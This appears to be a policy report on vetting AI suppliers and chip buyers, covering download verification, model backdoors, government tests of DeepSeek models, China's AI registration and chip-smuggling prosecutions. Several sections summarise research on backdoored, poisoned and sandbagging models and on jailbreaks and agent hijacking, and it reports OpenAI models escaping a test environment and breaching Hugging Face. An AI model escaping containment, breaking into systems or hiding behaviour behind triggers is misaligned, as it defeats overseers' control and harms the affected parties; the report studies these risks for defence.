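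### Checking a download

A supplier's ownership is weak evidence of whether a particular file is authentic. A buyer can check the file with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from it. Even a slight change to the file changes the hash, so a buyer whose hash matches the developer's has the file that the developer intended to publish.

An intruder who controls the download site might replace the file and the hash together. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, one such site. A digital signature protects better because the developer creates it with a secret key that the site does not hold. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models, but it helps only if developers sign their models and buyers check the signatures.

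In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed that a good test score is a poor substitute for checking where a model came from. It edited an open model to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under an account name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. If EleutherAI had signed its models, a buyer who checked for its signature would have noticed the impostor.

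Buyers should also check the file format, because some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the weights. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them.

A signature identifies a model's publisher, but not everything that went into the model. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro with those of Alibaba's Qwen and claimed that Huawei had copied Alibaba's model, which Huawei denied. A buyer barred from using certain developers' models would need a reliable way to tell whether another model was derived from one of them, and measuring statistical similarity between weights may not be reliable enough.

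The licence is easier to check. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it does not grant companies based in the EU the right to use models that handle images as well as text. A hospital in the EU could therefore download an authentic copy of Llama 4 and still have no right to run it.

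Customers who rent a hosted model never receive the weights file, so they can't check it and have to judge the service by how it behaves. The host may have compressed the weights to save money or set them up badly. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot published a tool for comparing the companies that host its Kimi K2 model, after finding large differences in how accurately they handled requests to use other software.

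### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Tests are good at finding faults that appear in ordinary use but much worse at finding a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model against examples of its own bad behaviour could make it better at recognising its real trigger, so that it looked safer than it was.

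Someone outside the supplier may be able to sabotage a model by tampering with its training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Subtle sabotage of a much larger model may be harder than triggering gibberish. But developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, so an honest supplier could plausibly ship a model that someone else had tampered with.

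How well examiners detect hidden behaviour depends heavily on what they can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues challenged four teams to find a secret goal that they had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data, so they have a better chance of finding hidden behaviour than a customer of a closed service, but a worse chance than the three successful teams had.

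In February 2026, Microsoft researchers announced a scanner that searches open weights for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. They reported a low rate of false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It works less well when the output varies, as when the trigger makes a model write flawed code, which is closer to what a competent saboteur would want.

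The UK AI Security Institute published an exercise in December 2025 in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do this reliably by questioning the models. Training a model on a correct answer restored its hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

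Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if standard cryptography is secure, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. Clean test results can be evidence against a backdoor, but an examiner cannot certify that a model has none.

Harmful conditional behaviour can also arise by accident. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time in ordinary cases, but 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike said this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. It found the pattern only because it thought to include politically sensitive subjects in its requests for code.

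### American tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The center ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China.

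Besides the agent-hijacking test, on which DeepSeek did so badly, the center tested security by asking the models for help with plainly malicious tasks. It used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

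The hijacking result matters more to an honest buyer than the jailbreak result. An office assistant built on a model that is easily hijacked might obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email, even if everyone in the office behaves well. A jailbreak requires a malicious user, and a malicious user with open weights can remove the model's refusals by further training, whether the developer is Chinese or American.

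The center also tested performance and price. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average to reach similar performance across 13 of the benchmarks. These numbers help a buyer choose a product, but they don't show whether a supplier can be trusted, and they went out of date as both sides released new models.

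Some of the benchmarks were private, which keeps developers from training on the questions but also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because gpt-oss was the only American model in the group that a buyer could download. None of the tests could rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

The center later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that the model censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that tests a model only in English could easily miss a problem that affects its Chinese-speaking users.

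### China's registration of AI services

The US center publishes findings without setting a pass mark, whereas China requires a supplier to pass an assessment before the public may use its model. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company applies to a provincial office, which examines the documents and tests the model before the national office decides.

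Under TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining the socialist system to discrimination and invasion of privacy. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would pass a 1,000-question test only about 3% of the time.

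The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept the same general approach.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered under the scheme, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 700 during 2025. Companies that build an app on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure. American chatbots such as ChatGPT are not on the lists. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple, which works with OpenAI elsewhere, had chosen his company's AI for iPhones in China.

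China has shown that a government can examine hundreds of models against a published test. But the test mostly concerns what a model says, especially about politics, and a model that passes could still write insecure code. The test also applies only to services offered to the public in China. DeepSeek can put weights on Hugging Face for foreigners without showing that they would pass, so a foreign buyer should not treat a Chinese registration as proof that downloaded weights are safe.

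### Is it futile to vet open weights?

Some argue that vetting is futile because nobody can recall published weights, and criminals will not consult an approved list. Approving the original file also does not cover the versions that other people make from it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 model with a single GPU and a budget of less than $200.

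This is a strong argument against relying on such vetting to prevent deliberate misuse. It is much weaker when buyers want to avoid a bad model, because most get their models through companies that would be harmed by supplying one. When Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, it said it had tested the model for safety. Its president, Brad Smith, later told the US Senate that Microsoft had changed the model to remove harmful side effects. He also said that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, so it had reached different conclusions about the weights and the supplier's service.

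Public buyers can refuse to pay for a product that contains a particular model, as the US Defense Department does with DeepSeek's models. If contractors disclose which models they use, buyers can keep that model out of their own systems, though they cannot stop a contractor's employee from downloading it at home.

Businesses can be held liable even if no regulator examines them. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for harm caused by the software's defects. A company that sells a medical assistant based on a free model therefore has a financial reason to test the model, even if the original developer can't be held liable.

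Only a review before publication could keep a dangerous model away from criminals. In August 2026, Trump administration officials previewed voluntary government reviews of this kind for advanced models. Open-weight models were exempt at the time, but Mitchell reports that the officials told companies they were considering including them. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because a company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall weights it has published.

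Testing closed models can at least give some warning about open ones. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said in its report on open weights that closed models' abilities are a good indication of what open models may do later. It recommended that the government encourage independent or official audits, and require them where it has the authority.

A compulsory licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are a harder case because a training program produces them and people can't read them as they read code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.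 American courts have long required film censors to decide quickly and to let a court review a refusal, and a licensing office for weights might have to do the same. Its decisions would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, which can publish from China, so American buyers would still have to check what they download.

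## Which risks does vetting catch, and which does it miss?

Suppose 200 companies apply to buy advanced AI chips, and ten of them plan to pass the chips to someone who is not allowed to have them. An examiner who rejects 70% of these diverters and 10% of the honest companies would stop seven diverters, admit three, and turn away 19 of the 190 honest companies.

Vetting reduces the share of diverters from 5% of applicants to 1.7% of the 174 companies admitted. But 19 of the 26 rejected companies were honest, so a rejection is only weak evidence that a company is a diverter. A stricter examiner might catch two more diverters, for a total of nine, but also reject 38 more honest companies, raising the share of honest applicants refused to 30%.

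These figures give every diverter equal weight. Suppose nine of the ten diverters want 1,000 chips each and the tenth wants 91,000. If the tenth is among the three that get in, 93,000 of the 100,000 chips are diverted, even though the examiner caught seven of the ten diverters. If the examiner catches the tenth, only 3,000 are diverted. Over many repetitions the test would stop 70% of the chips on average, but a government runs it only once and would stop either 7% or 97% of them. The large diverter probably also has a better than average chance of passing, because it can pay for lawyers, a real office and a data centre to show visitors.

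Rejected diverters can also try again under a new name, while an honest company usually has only one name to apply under. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success regardless of the earlier ones, a diverter that tries three times has a 66% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.7³).

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how much hardware can depend on one approval, whether or not the company diverted any of it. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and NVIDIA approved it within four days of its creation, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times. It became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of NVIDIA hardware up to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

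At four days old, Megaspeed had no trading record to check. Checking its owners was more promising, because its original parent was the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Under rules BIS introduced in October 2023, a Chinese ultimate parent triggered a licence requirement, so it mattered whether Megaspeed had really separated from 7Road. C4ADS describes the later ownership as opaque and says the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

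US officials became suspicious when they noticed that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reports. An applicant for the old Data Center VEU had to justify its chips by their intended use, so an examiner might have caught such a mismatch before the sale. Malaysia and Singapore were not then among the places where every buyer needed a licence, and nobody had to make the comparison in advance.

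The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. In June, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang.

Shipments may have continued after that. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments for another eight months, either from NVIDIA or through third parties. NVIDIA says the Commerce Department had given it permission. If so, officials knowingly let the trade continue, perhaps to see where the chips went. If not, NVIDIA stopped selling to a parent company but kept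 supplying its subsidiary, the sort of mistake the suspended Affiliates Rule was meant to prevent.

The inspections did little to settle whether chips were diverted. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had all conducted inspections or reviews and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The Malaysian ministry later said it had never cleared Speedmatrix, and on 13 November 2026 it announced that it was investigating whether any chips had left the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Singaporean authorities suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere.

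Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's chips were diverted. The Justice Department's November statement announced no charges against the company and referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). BIS nevertheless put the company on a trade blacklist that month, citing a significant risk of diversion. It did so more than two years after Megaspeed was created and well over a year after NVIDIA's own listing.

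### The American prosecutions

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. The accused include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia posed as an ordinary customer and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that more than $510 million worth went on to China.

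The indictment mentions an audit in August 2025. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly fooled inspectors by shipping the real servers to China and setting out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules. If the allegations are true, they undermine a basic assumption of the US system, because BIS relies on sellers to question buyers and people inside this seller were helping the buyer with its answers.

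Other schemes were simpler. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly bought NVIDIA chips for China using falsified contracts and shipping papers. Some payments came by wire transfer from China. A seller that compared the order with the customer's line of business should have questioned why an estate agent needed AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such comparisons as low, presumably because smugglers can register a company under a more plausible name.

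Accounts conflict on how many chips got through in the Janford case. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, counts 50 H200s among the chips that reached China. Fortune, citing the Justice Department, reports that officers disrupted that shipment and a second one of ten supercomputers. Fortune's version is more likely, because the government is asking a court to let it keep the 50 H200s.

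The Justice Department announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty that October to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Straw buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or countries that needed no licence. Warehouse workers then replaced NVIDIA's labels with labels for an invented brand. A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so a foreign buyer that uses a domestic front can avoid most of the vetting described so far. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) argues that the case raises questions about both large sellers and the authorities.

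In October 2026 prosecutors arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using papers that named false users and destinations. The buyers allegedly included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

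### What the Singapore sellers were told

Every seller is supposed to ask who the end user will be, and a case in Singapore concerns buyers' answers to that question. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying. The controller of another company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others. These charges appear in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

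Both answers describe an ordinary cloud business, and both came from registered companies. Aperia Cloud Services was even an official NVIDIA cloud partner, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo in *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*. A name check would have found nothing wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

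Prosecutors have since charged the next buyers in the chain. Two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The companies allegedly had reason to believe that the servers were linked to Aperia's crimes. At eight chips per server, which is common, that would be 7,336 chips from one supplier. The servers' final location is less clear. In March 2025 the minister told reporters only that they had gone to Malaysia, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

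### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted chips by reading loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered an NVIDIA GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a 96 million yuan bank loan. Reporters entered the serial number from the filing into a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack.

Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. On 30 November it said it had legally shipped the rack as a sample to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It had obtained every permit it needed and made the customer sign an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte has asked the customer, which it still has not named, for an explanation. How the rack reached Shanghai is still unknown.

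The same data centre held other restricted hardware. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a Blackwell server and 32 H200 servers in 2025 filings, before a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register opened a path for licensed H200 sales. In May 2025, Kezhan had received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, which the customs papers described as "storage chassis". The items were far too expensive for storage cases at $264,108 each, but the price would fit servers with NVIDIA's Hopper chips. The papers also gave the product code for computing servers, so an attentive customs officer could have noticed the contradiction.

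The data centre has links to Alice Huang, and Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there.

These discoveries have hurt honest companies too. After the November export rule took effect, NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In the invented example, that would be like rejecting all 200 applicants. Malaysia's trade minister urged NVIDIA instead to reveal its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, so his government apparently did not know who had bought the chips.

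In the cases where it is publicly known how the problem was discovered, it came to light after the sale, through an investigator's data, a tip-off or a journalist. This may make vetting look less effective than it is, because a company that a seller turns away rarely ends up in court or in the newspapers.

### How many chips have been diverted?

The best-known estimate of the whole smuggling market is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025, relying heavily on public reporting, they estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide partly because a few very large schemes could account for most of the total, and nobody knows how many of those remain undetected.

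C4ADS counted only what it could find in records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem. A search for chips would miss servers that smugglers describe as storage cases.

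Court cases involve much larger numbers. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up four American prosecutions. At about $30,000 per chip, the average in the C4ADS university purchases, $974 million would buy roughly 32,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the think tank's median for 2024 alone, even though the cases span several years. The calculation is crude because the prices include servers as well as chips.

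The total also depends on what counts as diverted. Faisal must be using the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in the Super Micro case, since the full $2.5 billion in sales would exceed his total by itself. The untraced remainder, about 66,000 chips at $30,000 each, may also have gone to China or may still be in Southeast Asia.

NVIDIA has disputed the overall scale of smuggling more than any particular estimate. For years it insisted that its products had no black market, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that Blackwell racks were too big to smuggle. The rack in Shanghai disproves Huang's claim. NVIDIA also argues that smuggled chips are hard to use, because a data centre is a complex system and the company does not support or repair restricted products. This argument is more plausible, and it means that 100,000 smuggled chips are probably worth less to China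 than 100,000 that NVIDIA supports. But banks accepted the Shanghai hardware as security for large loans, so they evidently thought it had value.

US officials have not fully accepted NVIDIA's assurances. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that officials had pointed out gaps in the company's checks on customers. None of the estimates includes chips that stayed in Malaysia or Singapore while Chinese companies used them over the internet.

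### The risks in turn

The table lists the main test at admission for each risk and the easiest way to evade that test. Sabotaged chips and stolen or backdoored weights differ from the other risks because the examiner has to inspect a product as well as a company.

| Risk | Main test at admission | Easiest way past it |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Company registers, credentials, site visits | Use a real company and lie about its role |
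| Hidden ownership | Searches of corporate filings | Hold the shares through a place with thin records |
| Resale | A signed promise | Break it |
| Remote access through an intermediary | Review of the operator's customer checks | Rent through a customer of the customer |
| Change of use after approval | A duty to report changes | Stay quiet |
| Supplier failure | Accounts, guarantees, insurance | Run into trouble after the accounts are signed |
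| Harmful use by a legitimate customer | A declared purpose | Declare an ordinary one |
| Conduct of the supplier's own AI systems | Usually none | No deception needed |

**False identity** is the risk that admission handles best, because a shell company struggles to produce accounts, staff and a building. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of everyone they meet with details the company submitted in advance. That comparison might have exposed the alleged impostor in the Super Micro case. Identity checks don't catch a real company that lies about what it will do, as the Singapore charges allege Aperia did.

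**Hidden ownership** is harder to catch. Specialist software can search corporate filings for links to blacklisted companies, and Avellar and Grunewald rate these enhanced checks as moderately effective before a sale. In the case of Shanghai Kezhan, a subsidiary connected to 7Road owns 16.7%, and a company called NeXPower Japan ultimately owns the rest. The Chinese business outlet Caixin says Alice Huang controls NeXPower, but staff at its registered address in Tokyo would not confirm that it was NeXPower's office. Kezhan is in Shanghai, so a headquarters test would catch it anyway. But if a company in Singapore had the same owners, a seller would see a small Chinese stake and a large Japanese one, and might reasonably approve the sale.

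**Resale** mostly escapes tests at admission because the buyer has not resold anything yet. The seller can check the buyer's record and obtain a promise about resale, as Gigabyte did. NVIDIA sells partly through a few big distributors, which supply many more small resellers. Under US law, NVIDIA and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it would divert the chips. The law does not let them deliberately avoid finding out, but even an honest seller knows less about where the chips are after one or two sales. The reseller itself can be liable even if it is foreign, though American prosecutors may have trouble reaching its records or owners.

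**Remote access through an intermediary** often used to be lawful, so examiners had no violation to catch. Senator Maria Cantwell, citing press reports, wrote in November 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A year earlier, the New York Times had reported that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to Cherney at Reuters.

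The November 2026 rule covers much of this. A planned Malaysian data centre, A201, will hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA servers and supply a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. If that is right, A201 will be far above the ceiling of 12 million TPP, and its supplier will need a licence.

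That works as long as the Chinese company appears on the customer list. If the data centre rents to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents to a software company in Dubai, which trains models for a client in Hangzhou, the rule still applies, but the chip seller would have to discover a client three contracts beyond the data centre. Every company in between would lose money if it did.

**Change of use after approval** is impossible to detect at admission because the decision comes later. It need not involve dishonesty. Bloomberg reported that Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site from Megaspeed to another cloud provider, Zenlayer. That is enough power for about 34,000 advanced chips, at roughly two kilowatts per chip including cooling. An examiner who had vetted the site by its tenants a few months earlier would have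 studied Megaspeed rather than Zenlayer. The new duty to seek authorisation for a restricted use helps when the operator knows the law and wants to obey it, but otherwise someone has to keep checking after admission.

**Supplier failure** calls for the financial tests that public buyers and clearing houses use. Export officials have little reason to apply these tests, so a company can import huge numbers of chips while short of money. In August 2026 the seller of a plot of land in Malaysia issued a default notice for RM225.9 million to MSFusion, which the seller's parent had described as a Megaspeed subsidiary. MSFusion paid within two weeks. Export enforcement can also cause failures, because a blacklisted cloud company loses its supply of new chips, and its honest customers may have to move to another provider.

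**Harmful use by a legitimate customer** gets past most tests because they focus on who the customer is. An American marketing company with American owners can rent 500 chips to train a system that writes fraudulent emails. The company breaks no ownership rule, and to the operator the work looks much like any other training run. The examiner can ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with the company's business, but a dishonest employee can exploit the employer's good reputation. China's tests for public AI services do examine a model's outputs, but they cover only a narrow set of harms.

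**The conduct of a supplier's own AI systems** falls outside the export tests. OpenAI was on the Emirates approved list in July 2026, the month its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. BIS's published criteria for that list do not cover how a company contains its own models, so a government would be wrong to treat a listing as general proof that a supplier is trustworthy. Adding containment to an export test would be awkward, because officials who are good at tracing shell companies are not the right people to judge whether an AI agent might escape from a test environment.

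### Does vetting deter diversion?

Vetting may still be useful despite these gaps. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can get past it. Vetting might also deter some would-be smugglers, and those who do try have to lie in writing. The evidence is much stronger for some of these three effects than for others.

There is reasonable evidence that evading export controls costs money. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smuggled servers with eight B200 chips were selling in China for about 50% more than similar ones in America. Some of that premium reflects scarcity, but smugglers also pay for front companies, extra freight, relabelling and, allegedly, roomfuls of fake servers. Chinese companies' interest in renting chips abroad also suggests that the best chips are hard to buy in China, since a company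 that could easily buy them at home would have less need to train models in Malaysia. But these are effects of export controls as a whole, and nobody has isolated the share that comes from vetting.

The added cost of deception matters more to small schemes than to big ones. Suppose a convincing front company costs $1 million to set up and the smuggler earns $5,000 per chip. A smuggler with 100 chips would lose money, while one with 10,000 would spend only 2% of its $50 million profit on the front. Singapore's police allege that one Aperia officer put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. If so, the business could have paid for a great deal of deception. Vetting may therefore deter most small diverters but do little to stop the few that handle most of the chips.

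The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Companies that decide not to apply leave no record, so researchers would have to infer their number from indirect evidence such as prices or changes in trade. The Justice Department points to 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration and an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties for export violations over the Biden years. These figures measure enforcement and could rise because smuggling is growing. Singapore charged three men in February 2025, and the case received worldwide attention. The GB300 rack still left Gigabyte for Malaysia later that year and ended up in Shanghai, so the charges did not deter everyone, though they may have deterred others.

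Vetting has helped prosecutors most, because it produces false statements that they can prosecute. Singapore does not enforce American export law, and its minister said the Aperia case was not directly tied to US export controls. Police could still charge the officers because Dell and the other sellers had asked who would use the servers and had allegedly received a false answer. Each charge of fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore also said that in February 2026 it had barred Alice Huang from returning because she gave investigators inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed.

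Most of these prosecutions are unfinished. Hsu's guilty plea shows that the American cases can succeed, but several of the accused live outside the United States, and one of the three men in the Super Micro case is a fugitive.

A customer's false statement can also protect the seller. Because liability depends on knowledge, a server maker that holds a signed end-user form can say that its customer deceived it. Often this will be true. But this defence gives sellers a reason to collect signatures and check nothing further, unless BIS also punishes those that ignored an obvious warning, such as a customer buying more chips than its data centres can hold.

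## What keeps an admitted supplier honest afterwards?

In October 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, one of its first five validated end users (VEUs). In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing ties to the Chinese military that SMIC denied. Whether the company had changed or only Washington's opinion of it, exporters could no longer rely on the 2007 approval to decide whether to trust SMIC.

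Admission decisions go out of date because owners sell their shares, customers leave and chips are put to new uses. Suppose 5% of admitted companies change each year in a way that would have made the examiner reject them. After five years, 23% would fail the original test (1 − 0.95⁵), even if none had lied when they applied.

A gatekeeper can put an end date on its approval, as BIS did for G42 and Core42, but this makes officials review the company only once more. A duty to report changes relies on the company's honesty, so someone also has to keep checking the company.

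### Ten ways to check

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods they think the US government could put in place within about a year. BIS, the seller or an independent auditor could carry them out, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

| Method | Who performs it | Data needed | What it could detect | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
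| Document checks | Seller, auditor or BIS | Licences, invoices, shipping and warehouse records | Shipments that differ from the licence | Partly established | Low |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | Serial numbers, rack plans, inventory | Missing or fake chips | Established | High |
| Fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Live video, inventory | Chips leaving the site | Partly established | Medium |
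| Guided video tour | Auditor or BIS | Live video, inventory | Missing chips | Partly established | Medium |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor chooses, owner ships | Register of chips and owners | Chips that have left the country | Novel | High |
| Location by signal delay | Chipmaker, with sellers or owners | Response times, each chip's secret key | Chips running in the wrong region | Novel | High |
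| Enhanced customer checks | Seller or auditor | Corporate filings | Hidden owners, before the sale | Established | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | Auditor and BIS | The seller's files and sales records | Sellers that skipped their checks | Partly established | Medium |
| Comparing use with line of business | Auditor | Declared use, business records | Implausible customers | Partly established | Low |
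| Audit of computing power | Cloud provider reports, auditor or BIS reviews | Allocation logs, bills, usage | Customers above a limit | Novel | Medium |

The effectiveness ratings are the two researchers' judgement, and nobody has tested them. "High" means a method is hard to evade even for a state-backed buyer. That rating seems generous for on-site inspection, given that replica servers allegedly fooled inspectors in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for tampered labels and check that the machines work. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

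An inspector also needs to know how many chips should be in the building. BIS's licence and export records show what a company has received over the years rather than what it holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although the abolished Data Center VEU did.

Video inspections are cheaper. An auditor can tell the staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to play a recording or an AI-generated fake. Each fixed camera should be in view of another so that nobody can tamper with it unseen.

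Random return requests don't require a site visit. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A company that has secretly sold 400 of its 2,000 chips would have about an 11% chance of still having all the chips requested in ten random draws (0.8¹⁰). The disruption should be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA processors at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% were replaced each year. But the study covered the A100 and H100, and in newer racks several chips can share one board, so an owner might have to remove more chips than BIS requested.

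Most of these methods confirm what a company has declared. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s similarly concentrated on known facilities, and they missed a secret weapons programme. Whistleblowers can help uncover undeclared activity. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and the Singapore server case began with a tip-off.

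### Auditing the computing power each customer uses

Counting chips shows where they are but not who is using them. For that, an auditor has to look at the cloud provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers work out each customer's total with this formula:

operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips

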